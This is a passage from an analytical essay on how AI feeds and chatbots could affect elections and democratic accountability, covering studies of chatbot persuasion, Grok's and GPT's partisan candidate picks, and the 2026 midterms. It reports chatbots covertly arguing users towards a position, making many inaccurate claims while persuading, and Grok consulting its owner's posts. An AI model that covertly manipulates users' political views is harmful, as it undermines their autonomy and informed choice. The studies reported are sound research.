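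The 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues established that X's ranking favoured conservative posts and moved some people's opinions in that direction, but not that Musk wanted this. Earlier research had found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. X's ranked feed also had fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one (11% against 27%) and more from entertainers and activists of both sides. A system built to raise engagement might produce this mix even if its owner had no political aim.

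Most of the change in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, though the sample was too small to be sure. If that is right, an owner who biases a feed will mostly influence people already receptive to his side.

A chatbot's owner can influence which sources it consults or add a line of instructions that users never see. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison discovered that Grok, the chatbot built into X, was looking up Musk's posts before it answered controversial questions, as reported in Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). The owner's opinions could therefore get into the answers, though this doesn't show that Musk asked for it. A model with information about who owns it might look up the owner's views without being instructed to.

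In a larger test before the 2026 American midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, and told them to name one candidate. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%. The local electorate made only a limited difference. According to *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

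Convovo put its questions through the interface for software developers. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer them, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see when they use ChatGPT. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, later used simple workarounds to get largely similar recommendations from the apps. But few voters are likely to try such workarounds, and only 8% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they used chatbots for election information.

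Grok's choices seem to have depended heavily on its search results, which included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and material from X in 41%. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also found extra instructions hidden from the user in some requests to Grok, though such instructions are common in chatbots and need not be political.

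A political lean that matches the owner's politics is weak evidence that the owner put it there, because a model can also pick up a lean from its training text or from the websites it searches. Grok's 92% matches the politics of Musk, who campaigned for the Republicans. But GPT leaned even more strongly the other way, although OpenAI says that ChatGPT should have no political bias in either direction.

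Courts and regulators can demand internal records that outside researchers never see, but they have not yet settled the matter. The European Union fined X 120 million euros in late 2025. Regulators said X's blue checkmarks were deceptive and could expose users to scams (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X is challenging the fine in court. The European Commission also announced a separate inquiry into Grok and extended an investigation of X's recommender systems that had begun in December 2023 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*).

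The French case bears more directly on politics. The alleged offences include boosting far-right content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). In May 2026 investigating judges took over the case, which covers alleged abuse of algorithms, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk has called the investigation politically motivated. In October the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused him of using X to harass European leaders and shape their countries' politics, according to AFP's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). Barrot's government has its own interest in the dispute because a presidential election is due in spring 2027.

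## How far can AI persuasion move votes?

An owner who biases a feed or a chatbot gains votes only if the bias changes people's minds, and research on election campaigns suggests that this is hard. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews much of that research. The starkest result comes from the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who in 2017 combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising with nine of their own on personal contact. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

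Repetition doesn't seem to help much either. Another experiment in the review showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, and found only very small effects on who turned out.

These experiments measure what extra contact does to people who have already heard plenty from both sides, so they don't show what would happen to a candidate who stopped campaigning. One study came closer to testing this by removing political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. It found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates, though these people could still see adverts elsewhere.

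Barnes gave a reason to expect results like these. If strangers could easily talk people into acting against their own interests, they would have exploited our ancestors, and evolution would have favoured those who were harder to sway. Her argument covers brief encounters with sources people have no reason to trust, such as most adverts and canvassers, and is weaker for friends. It may also be weaker for votes than for money, because a single vote almost never changes the voter's own life, so she loses little if someone persuades her to change it.

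### What a chatbot can do in nine minutes

Unlike an advert, a chatbot can answer a voter's particular objections. The largest test of this is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot, which tried to move them towards a set position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues and 19 models, and the average persuasive conversation lasted nine minutes.

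The most persuasive standard model, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points. Conversation accounts for part of such effects. In one of the experiments, talking to GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message it wrote.

The researchers then compared several ways to make a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
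|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, used with open models | 2.32 |
| The same method, used with leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
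| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point gap probably comes from what OpenAI did after the initial training, which the researchers could not observe. OpenAI may not have been aiming for persuasion, in which case a company could make its chatbot noticeably more persuasive without meaning to.

The reward model works much like Chai's, but it picks the reply most likely to change the person's opinion instead of the one most likely to keep them talking. It was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations. The method made a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI may therefore spread well beyond the largest companies, though those companies would still have much larger audiences than anyone else.

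The small gain from personalisation is surprising, given how much people worry about it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But Hackenburg's chatbots were given at most a person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. A video app has years of viewing records, and nobody has shown how much more persuasive those would make tailored messages.

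Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which conflicts with the results for GPT-4o. Hackenburg's experiments were much larger, so I would normally trust them more on this point.

The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims, but their claims were less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling one model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims.

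Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot using the best combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and people who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. In a follow-up to one experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

### From issues to candidates and actions

Most people know less about a policy than about the presidential candidates, and are less loyal to it. Hause Lin and colleagues therefore tested chatbots that argued for a candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises their experiments for *Nature*. In the main experiment, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election.

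The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

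The effects were much larger elsewhere. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, tested around their countries' 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In Massachusetts, the effect on views of a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs was also in double figures. That could be because few people have a settled view on psychedelics, but it is less clear why Canadians and Poles moved so much further than Americans. David Rand, a senior author on both this study and Hackenburg's, told Scientific American that the findings go against the usual view that people's minds are extremely difficult to change about politics.

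However, a shift of a few points on a rating scale may not change any votes. A Trump supporter whose rating moves towards Harris, from 5 to 9 out of 100, will still vote for Trump. The shift matters most among people near the middle, and there are usually fewer of them.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured something closer to a vote. In conversations of about seven minutes, chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. People who heard the case for the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who talked to a chatbot about something neutral.

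Facts changed opinions most, but in the second experiment the fact-based approach got the fewest extra signatures of the eight approaches tested. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. A party might therefore get more from a chatbot by sending it to its own supporters before election day. But signing a petition online takes a minute, while voting can take an hour and a trip across town, so the effect on signing may not carry over to voting.

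Chatbots may already be more persuasive than anyone a campaign could hire. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. If AI beats world champions in written conversation, its influence is limited by how many people are willing to talk to it.

### When nobody has agreed to listen

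The participants in these studies had signed up for paid research. Hackenburg's participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their full fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. Still, they had set aside time for a survey, unlike someone looking at her phone on a bus. In Lin's experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

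Suppose a party offers every voter in a city a conversation with its chatbot. If 1% accept and the chatbot moves them by 10 points, the average effect across the city is a tenth of a point, which is no better than an advert. The effect could be smaller still, because the people who accept are likely to be interested in politics already and to have made up their minds.

Products that people already use for hours could remove this limit, because their owners don't have to recruit anyone. Users may also have come to trust a chatbot that has helped them with work or that they have confided in, and it could raise a political subject gently, over many conversations. The first step of the chain therefore matters to the third, because a company could also use the time people spend on entertainment or companionship to persuade them.

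Kalla, who had helped to establish the zero average for campaign contact, has now tested this idea with two colleagues. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. People used it for four weeks, during which their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for another eight weeks:

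- One group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- Another group used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The last group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers also counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a "yes" vote in a hypothetical referendum. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed the result by 1 percentage point (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7), and one open conversation changed it by 21 points.

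The main obstacle was that people rarely talked about anything related to basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the app, and the share rose to 60%. If the whole effect came from those 60%, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations per person, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark about basic income in an answer about household budgets seems to persuade people much less than ten minutes of argument.

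The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. If only 40% of that effect lasted a month, as in Hackenburg's follow-up, the remainder would still be about four times the effect of the hidden arguments. The weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that the effect of the hidden arguments was growing.

In a separate test before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the same chatbot, which gave some of them a rosy view and others a balanced one. The rosy version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a familiar assistant can covertly shift people's opinions on a subject once they are discussing it. Companies might find this easiest with subjects that users already bring up, such as social media and AI.

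This is the best evidence so far on persuasion in everyday use, and it counts against the idea that a popular assistant can quietly steer its users towards whatever views its owner prefers. It is weaker evidence about companions and feeds. Barnes imagined people who had chosen to talk to a companion for months and had grown attached to it, while Velez's participants were paid to use a general assistant for four weeks. A feed can also show political content to users who haven't mentioned politics, such as a political clip between two recipes. The feed experiments on X suggest that this can move some opinions, though by much less than an open conversation with a chatbot.

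An owner could make a chatbot less patient, but users might notice. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and people quickly saw that something was wrong. A chatbot is less able to change people's minds if they think it is politically biased, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found in conversations about economics.

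### Elections since 2024

Simon and Altay argue that generative AI had little influence on the 2024 elections compared with older causes, such as politicians' willingness to lie. Some commentators had predicted that it would cause chaos, but Simon and Altay think its small influence was predictable. To change a vote, AI content has to reach a voter who is already overwhelmed with messages, hold her attention and outweigh a party loyalty she may have had since childhood.

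They also doubt that better fakes would make much difference. Someone who wants to believe a damaging story about a politician will accept an old photograph with a false caption, so a perfect AI video adds little. Most people still get their political news from a few sources they trust. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites a survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics.

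The argument is persuasive about fake videos and mass-produced articles but less complete about conversation. Simon and Altay wrote in July 2025, a few months before *Nature* and *Science* published the large chatbot experiments. Vargiu and Nai concluded from those experiments that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale" from advertising. Simon and Altay had already accepted that chatbots can change opinions, but they argued that campaigns can still reach people more cheaply in the old ways, and that nobody knew whether people would talk politics with a chatbot unless someone paid them. Velez's results support them on that.

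Sceptics had said that personalising political messages has little or no extra effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found one in experiments large enough to detect it, though it was under half a point. Their finding about accuracy also bears on the hope in the essay that chatbots persuade best when the evidence is on their side. Facts do seem to persuade people, but a chatbot can present many false claims as facts, and the person talking to it has no time to check them.

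The absence of an obvious disaster in 2024 rules out large effects of AI on votes, but not small ones. If AI moved a national vote by a tenth of a point, no one could detect the change among everything else that happened that year.

Lin's 2025 experiments show that chatbots could persuade Canadian and Polish volunteers during real campaigns, but not that any party used such a chatbot on a large scale or that one changed either result. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters by June 2026, but such reports are little help in estimating how many people replied or changed their minds.

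It is too early for studies of the November 2026 American midterms that compare campaign contact with turnout records, and the evidence so far is mostly about exposure. Few Americans said they used chatbots for election information, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to recommend candidates, so chatbots probably didn't persuade large numbers of people to change sides. This evidence would not reveal a small tilt in the answers to other questions, however. Velez's experiment, which ended about a month before the vote, comes closest to measuring what such a tilt could do.

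### A worked example

A small effect can still matter in a close race, if it reaches enough people. Suppose that 5 million people vote in a state, and compare two plans for helping one candidate. In the first, her campaign invites people to talk to its own chatbot, which openly argues for her a month before the election. In the second, the owner of a popular chatbot has it quietly favour her for the eight weeks up to election day. The change in her lead is

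$$\text{change in lead} = 2 \times V \times r \times o \times s \times k$$

where $V$ is the number of voters, $r$ is the share the chatbot reaches, $o$ is the share of those who favour her opponent, $s$ is the share of these who switch, and $k$ is the share of the effect that lasts until they vote. The 2 is there because each switch takes a vote from her opponent as well as giving her one.

All the inputs below are assumptions, though some are based on the experiments.

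| Assumption | Campaign's open chatbot | Owner's hidden tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Voters ($V$) | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Share reached ($r$) | 1% | 30% |
| Share who favour the opponent ($o$) | 50% | 50% |
| Share of these who switch ($s$) | 3% | 0.3% |
| Share of the effect that lasts ($k$) | One-third | All |
| **Change in lead** | **500 votes** | **4,500 votes** |

The 3% comes from Lin's American results of 1.5 and 3.9 points. It is generous because it treats every point on the scale as one switched vote per hundred people. The 0.3% assumes hidden persuasion is a tenth as strong as an open conversation, which is roughly what Velez and colleagues found. Because the chatbot keeps persuading people until election day, I assume none of the hidden effect fades.

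The hidden tilt has a much weaker effect on each person, but it changes nine times as many votes because it reaches 30 times as many people and there is no month-long delay in which its effect can fade. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. That seems right about the effect on a typical user, but a company with a very large audience might not need a large effect on each user. A lead of 4,500 votes, or 0.09% of the votes cast, would decide only an extremely close election.

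The result depends heavily on the 0.3% figure. The plausible range for Velez's hidden effect starts at about zero, and if the true effect is zero, the owner gains nothing however many people use the chatbot. Basic income was also a favourable subject, because few people have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. A famous presidential candidate would probably be harder to promote. An obscure candidate for a state office might be easier, and if three times as many people switched, the gain would be 13,500 votes.

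The calculation leaves out turnout, where the petition experiments suggest chatbots may be more useful. Getting one more supporter to vote adds one vote to the lead, while winning over an opponent's voter adds two, but supporters are easier to find and more willing to listen. The calculation also assumes that no other chatbot pushes the other way. Grok and GPT leaned towards opposite parties in Convovo's tests, so if both swayed voters, their effects would partly cancel out, and the company with more users among persuadable voters would have the advantage.

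## How could citizens lose control of those who govern them?

A politically biased chatbot might decide a very close election, but citizens could also lose control of their government even if nobody interferes with the result. Elections give citizens control only if voters keep governments that serve them and remove those that don't.

### What accountability requires

Suppose a government promises shorter hospital waits, and four years later the waits have doubled. To hold it to account, citizens need to have formed their own view of what matters, because otherwise the government could satisfy them by changing what they ask for. They have to notice that the waits have grown and that the government is responsible. They also need to be able to elect a different government or support a law that limits what this one can do.

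Preferences shaped by engagement-optimised content could weaken citizens' control over their government. Nina, who learned from her feed to enjoy seeing her political opponents humiliated, may care less about hospitals than she used to. A government can please her by picking fights, which costs less than hiring nurses. She is also less likely to hear about long hospital waits, even if nobody hides them, because a clip about hospital statistics won't hold her attention as long as a clip of a politician losing his temper.

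A voter who notices long hospital waits may still refuse to vote for the only party that could replace the government. If she expects that party to abuse its power, she has a reason to put up with the waits under her own. The political philosopher John Rawls thought that a just democracy is stable only if citizens trust people with different values to keep to fair rules. Benton (2025), in *The Commodification of Attention, Distrust & Resentment*, argues that engagement-optimised feeds may erode this trust by spreading hateful, extremist and false posts.

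Benton accepts that such distrust is much older than AI. Feeds probably add to it, but in an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, showing people fewer hostile posts made them feel only slightly warmer towards the other side.

In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues distinguish AI's effects on citizens' ability to make informed choices from its effects on how elections are run. An observer who checked only how Nina's election was run would call it free and fair.

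### What a government would do with cheap persuasion

A government can benefit from a feed that a company built to sell adverts, even if nobody planned for it to. A government might also shape opinion on purpose. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, uses a mathematical model to examine what distribution of opinion such a government would aim for.

In the model, a ruling group, or elite, can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can pay to move opinion. Small shifts are cheap, but the cost climbs steeply as the shift grows, because it is much harder to change a whole society's mind than a small group's. Suppose the elite gains $H$ from getting its way, and moving opinion by a share $x$ of the public costs $kx^2$. In the final period, when it has no future to plan for, the largest shift worth paying for is $\Delta$, where

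$$k\Delta^2 = H, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{H/k}$$

If the benefit is 1 and the cost is 25 times the square of the shift, then $\Delta$ is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. When 35% of people support the elite's policy, the elite needs another 15 points. These cost $25 \times 0.15^2 = 0.56$, which is less than the benefit, so the elite goes ahead. When only 25% support it, the elite needs another 25 points, which would cost 1.56, so it gives up.

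Now suppose AI cuts the cost of shifting public opinion to a quarter of what it was, or 6.25 times the square of the shift. The range doubles to 40 points, so the elite can win from as little as 10% support. Majority rule still holds, because half the public supports the policy by the time the elite enacts it. But public opposition now stops the elite only when it is too expensive to change.

An elite that expects to stay in power also has to consider next year. Say that 60% of people support a trade deal. The elite wants the deal this year, but there is an even chance that it will want to cancel it next year. At the original cost, if it leaves opinion alone now, it faces a 50% chance of having to pay 0.25 next year for a 10-point shift to bring support down to 50%, an expected cost of 0.125. If it instead lowers support to 57% now for 0.02, it can expect to pay 0.06 next year, for a total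 of about 0.08. The deal passes this year either way, so the elite expects to save money by making its own policy less popular.

Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this position either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, where changing policy later takes the least persuasion. The cheaper persuasion becomes, the faster the elite moves opinion. Better forecasting can counteract this, because an elite that is fairly sure it will want the same policy next year has less reason to prepare for a change.

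"Polarization" in the model means only that opinion is evenly divided. People could split 50–50 on a trade deal without disliking each other, so the result doesn't predict the hostility that the feed experiments measured.

### Why two rivals might lock opinion in

An even split is less attractive to an elite that is about to hand power to a rival, because the rival could tip it just as easily. Suppose elite A rules this year and elite B rules next year, and they always want opposite things. A wants a trade deal now, and there is an even chance that A will still want it next year. If A leaves support for the deal at 60%, B will get its way next year whether it wants the deal or not.

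A can prevent this by raising support to 70%. B would then have to spend 1 to gain 1, so it has no reason to try. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". Whether it is worth creating depends on the cost of persuasion:

| | Original cost | A quarter of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shift B would pay for | 20 points | 40 points |
| Support A needs to keep B out | 70% | 90% |
| Cost to A of getting there from 60% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
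| Expected benefit to A next year | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Does A lock opinion in? | Yes | No |

So cheaper persuasion removes the lock in this example. A leaves opinion at 60%, and if B wants the deal cancelled, it pulls opinion down to 50%. If the cost fell below 4 times the square of the shift, B could afford to overturn even unanimous support, and no lock would be possible. In Kunievsky's simulations of longer contests, opinion can likewise settle well to one side when persuasion is expensive, but it converges on an even split when persuasion is cheap.

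The model makes strong assumptions: there is one yes-or-no policy, only the elite in power can move opinion, and opinion stays where the elite puts it until someone moves it again. But in the chatbot experiments, most of the effect faded within a month. If opinion drifts back, the elite gains less from shaping it for next year, which weakens both the incentive to split opinion evenly and the lock.

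The rulers also take turns on a fixed timetable, and voters never remove anyone, so the model can't show accountability breaking down. It shows what rulers would want to do if persuasion were cheap, but it doesn't establish whether AI will make it cheap enough.

The model also doesn't depend on rulers being selfish. It fits a health ministry that spends money to win support for a vaccine just as well as it fits a corrupt government.

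### When the state needs its citizens less

Citizens have influenced governments through their work and taxes as well as their votes and opinions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served people's interests partly because they needed people to pay taxes, fight and staff offices. A government that depends on skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. It also has to be careful what it orders, because police officers and soldiers can refuse.

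AI could weaken this dependence without changing how anyone votes. If AI systems did most work, a government could fund itself by taxing the companies that own them. Automated security forces wouldn't refuse orders or side with protesters. Elections might continue, but a government would have less to lose by ignoring the public, and politicians would increasingly rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

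Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't need to tax its people has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. The comparison is useful, but the outcome isn't inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Much may depend on how strong a country's institutions are when the new money arrives.

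The argument about culture is similar. Recipes, customs, religions and political ideas have always needed people to learn them and pass them on. Harmful ones could spread too, but customs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI systems can now write, select and spread cultural material themselves, so an idea could keep spreading even if it harmed the people exposed to it.

Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes threatening personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the pattern persisted partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

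Culture delivered through an engagement-optimised feed still depends on people, but only on their attention. A village custom that left everyone tired and lonely would have harmed the village, whereas a video app can leave its viewers a little lonelier each year and still make money, provided they keep opening it.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that trying to fix one of these problems can make another worse. A government that regulates AI content to protect people gains power over what they see. If it pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people rely on the government for money just as it stops depending on them.

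Governments still get most of their taxes from people and their work, so this is mainly a forecast. It also depends on how much work AI takes over, which we can't learn from the persuasion experiments.

### Does the loss of control begin with culture?

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats the economy, culture and the state as systems that affect one another. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that disempowerment starts with culture. Sahoo uses the term "memetic capture" for a process in which AI systems take over how culture is made, chosen and passed on, until it no longer serves people and they cannot tell that this has happened.

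Sahoo describes several ways AI can displace people. It can make stories and videos and decide who sees them, as Kuaishou's system already does for adverts. It can also replace the friends and advisers with whom people work out what they value, a role companion chatbots could fill.

Sahoo argues that people usually notice when they lose a job or when their votes stop counting, but a change in what they want just feels like wanting something different. If enough people change in this way, they may elect politicians who share their new values and regulate AI lightly, which leads to more AI in the culture. Sahoo concludes that elections, boycotts and public consultations don't protect people enough, because they work only if people can see that something is wrong.

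Sahoo writes that this "is not a speculative future", because recommendation algorithms have already proved able to radicalise political debate, shift election results and erode trust in institutions. But Sahoo cites only two works in support, both from 2014, so they could not have covered effects in the decade that followed.

The later feed experiments support only part of the claim. Some found that a ranked feed spread outrage or changed a few opinions, but none showed a recommender changing who won an election. The experiments could have missed wider effects, so Sahoo may still be right.

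The idea that people cannot notice is also too strong. Many of the smartphone users Allcott and colleagues surveyed wanted to cut down, and Nina knew in March what the clips were doing to her. Sahoo's argument is more convincing about someone who grew up with such a feed, because she would have no earlier preferences to compare with her current ones.

### Turning users against regulation

People who notice a problem can ask for a law to fix it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies have a financial reason to resist some of these laws, and that the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes to smoking. A company with a popular app can also speak directly to the people the law is meant to protect.

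In March 2024 TikTok showed American users a message urging them to call their representatives about a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Users flooded congressional offices with calls, but a House committee approved the bill unanimously the same day, and it became law the following month. Uber and Lyft had more success in 2020, when they used their apps to promote a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. The measure passed, but the companies and their allies also spent about $200 million on the campaign, so it is hard to say how much the messages mattered.

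A low response rate matters less in lobbying than in winning votes. If 1% of an app's 100 million American users called Congress, they would make a million calls, or about 2,300 for each member of the House. The callers might already oppose the law, in which case the company wouldn't have to change anyone's mind.

These appeals were public, so legislators knew who had prompted the calls. A chatbot that flattered its industry whenever someone asked about it would be harder to detect, and Velez and colleagues' test with social media suggests that this approach could work.

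Companies may not need to persuade the public if they can persuade the government. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that a presidential order on AI regulation "challenges the will of voters" in both Republican and Democratic states.

### The 2026 midterms

The American midterms of November 2026 are the best evidence so far that the AI industry can't easily buy the policies it wants. The industry campaigned mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are groups that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben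 Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

A rival network, Public First, campaigned for stronger safeguards with support from Anthropic, so some of the industry's money went to each side. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, $21.3 million of it on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who co-authored New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

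Leading the Future's money may have helped to defeat Bores, an advocate of AI regulation, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

Leading the Future then mostly avoided close races. Its super PACs entered only one competitive general election, spending $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Voters also decided 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres against the industry. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, concluded that the industry's groups had failed and that members of Congress would now fear them less.

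A campaign group can influence politicians without persuading any voters. If legislators believe that opposing an industry will cost them their seats, they may drop a bill before anyone debates it. Groups can encourage this belief by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC advertised a success rate of about 92%, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

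The midterms are imperfect evidence of what money can do. Groups that favoured AI safety or were hostile to the industry spent $44.4 million, while the industry's side spent $27.9 million (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). Democrats also did extremely well nationwide, so Graham might have lost even without AI money in the race.

It is unclear how much AI affected the result. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats. But Hashim thinks AI did not decide how people voted outside some local races and ballot measures. Both accounts can be right, because a voter may care a lot about data centres and still vote for their usual party.

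The ballot measures do show citizens noticing something they disliked and acting on it, against the wishes of a rich industry. However, a data centre is much easier to see than a gradual change in what people want. The industry's groups were also funding election campaigns, so their poor results are weak evidence of what a company could do by adjusting its own feed or chatbot.

### Helping citizens deliberate

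AI could also help people form their own views and make them known. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which members of a group privately wrote down their opinions on a disputed issue. A language model trained to win as much endorsement from the group as possible then turned these opinions into a statement for the whole group. People preferred its statements to human-written ones, and the process helped them converge on one side of the argument.

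Like AdLlama, the method trains a model to write text that people will choose. But AdLlama's reward comes from the people who click, so an advert can do well even if most people ignore or dislike it, whereas a group statement that half the members strongly liked and the rest strongly disliked would score badly.

Other experiments used AI to improve the discussion. Americans arguing about gun control accepted about two-thirds of a language model's suggestions for politer wording. They then found the conversations better and showed more respect for their opponents' right to disagree. Adding a language model to mixed groups of Afghan citizens discussing contentious political issues widened the range of ideas that women contributed.

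Agreement alone doesn't show that citizens are in control. In Kunievsky's model, 70% of the public may agree on a trade deal because a ruling elite paid to shift opinion and lock out its rival. Agreement reached through an AI-assisted deliberation is better evidence of control only if people can see the opposing arguments and reject the AI's statement. Whoever runs the deliberation also chooses the question and the model. Summerfield and colleagues warn that an AI summary may leave out essential details or distort what people meant, and a government could use a biased summary to claim public support it doesn't have.

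## What could companies and lawmakers change?

Most remedies for engagement-optimised content address only one part of the problem. A time limit can help people who watch for longer than they want to, but the app still chooses what they see until the limit is reached. A ban on political adverts makes one kind of persuasion harder but doesn't address overuse. Companies have tested several remedies, and lawsuits have made some of the results public.

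### Time limits and reminders

When Allcott and colleagues let people set firm limits on their own apps, use fell by 16%. TikTok and Meta offer tools that look similar, and list them in the yearly risk reports that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires from the largest companies. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a Knight-Georgetown Institute study, compared those reports with internal documents released in American lawsuits.

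The risk reports describe the tools but give little evidence that they work. For example, TikTok reported that 2.6 million EU users had filtered out particular words or hashtags, but didn't say what share of its users this was. The internal documents do give shares for several other tools:

| Tool | Share who used it |
|---|---|
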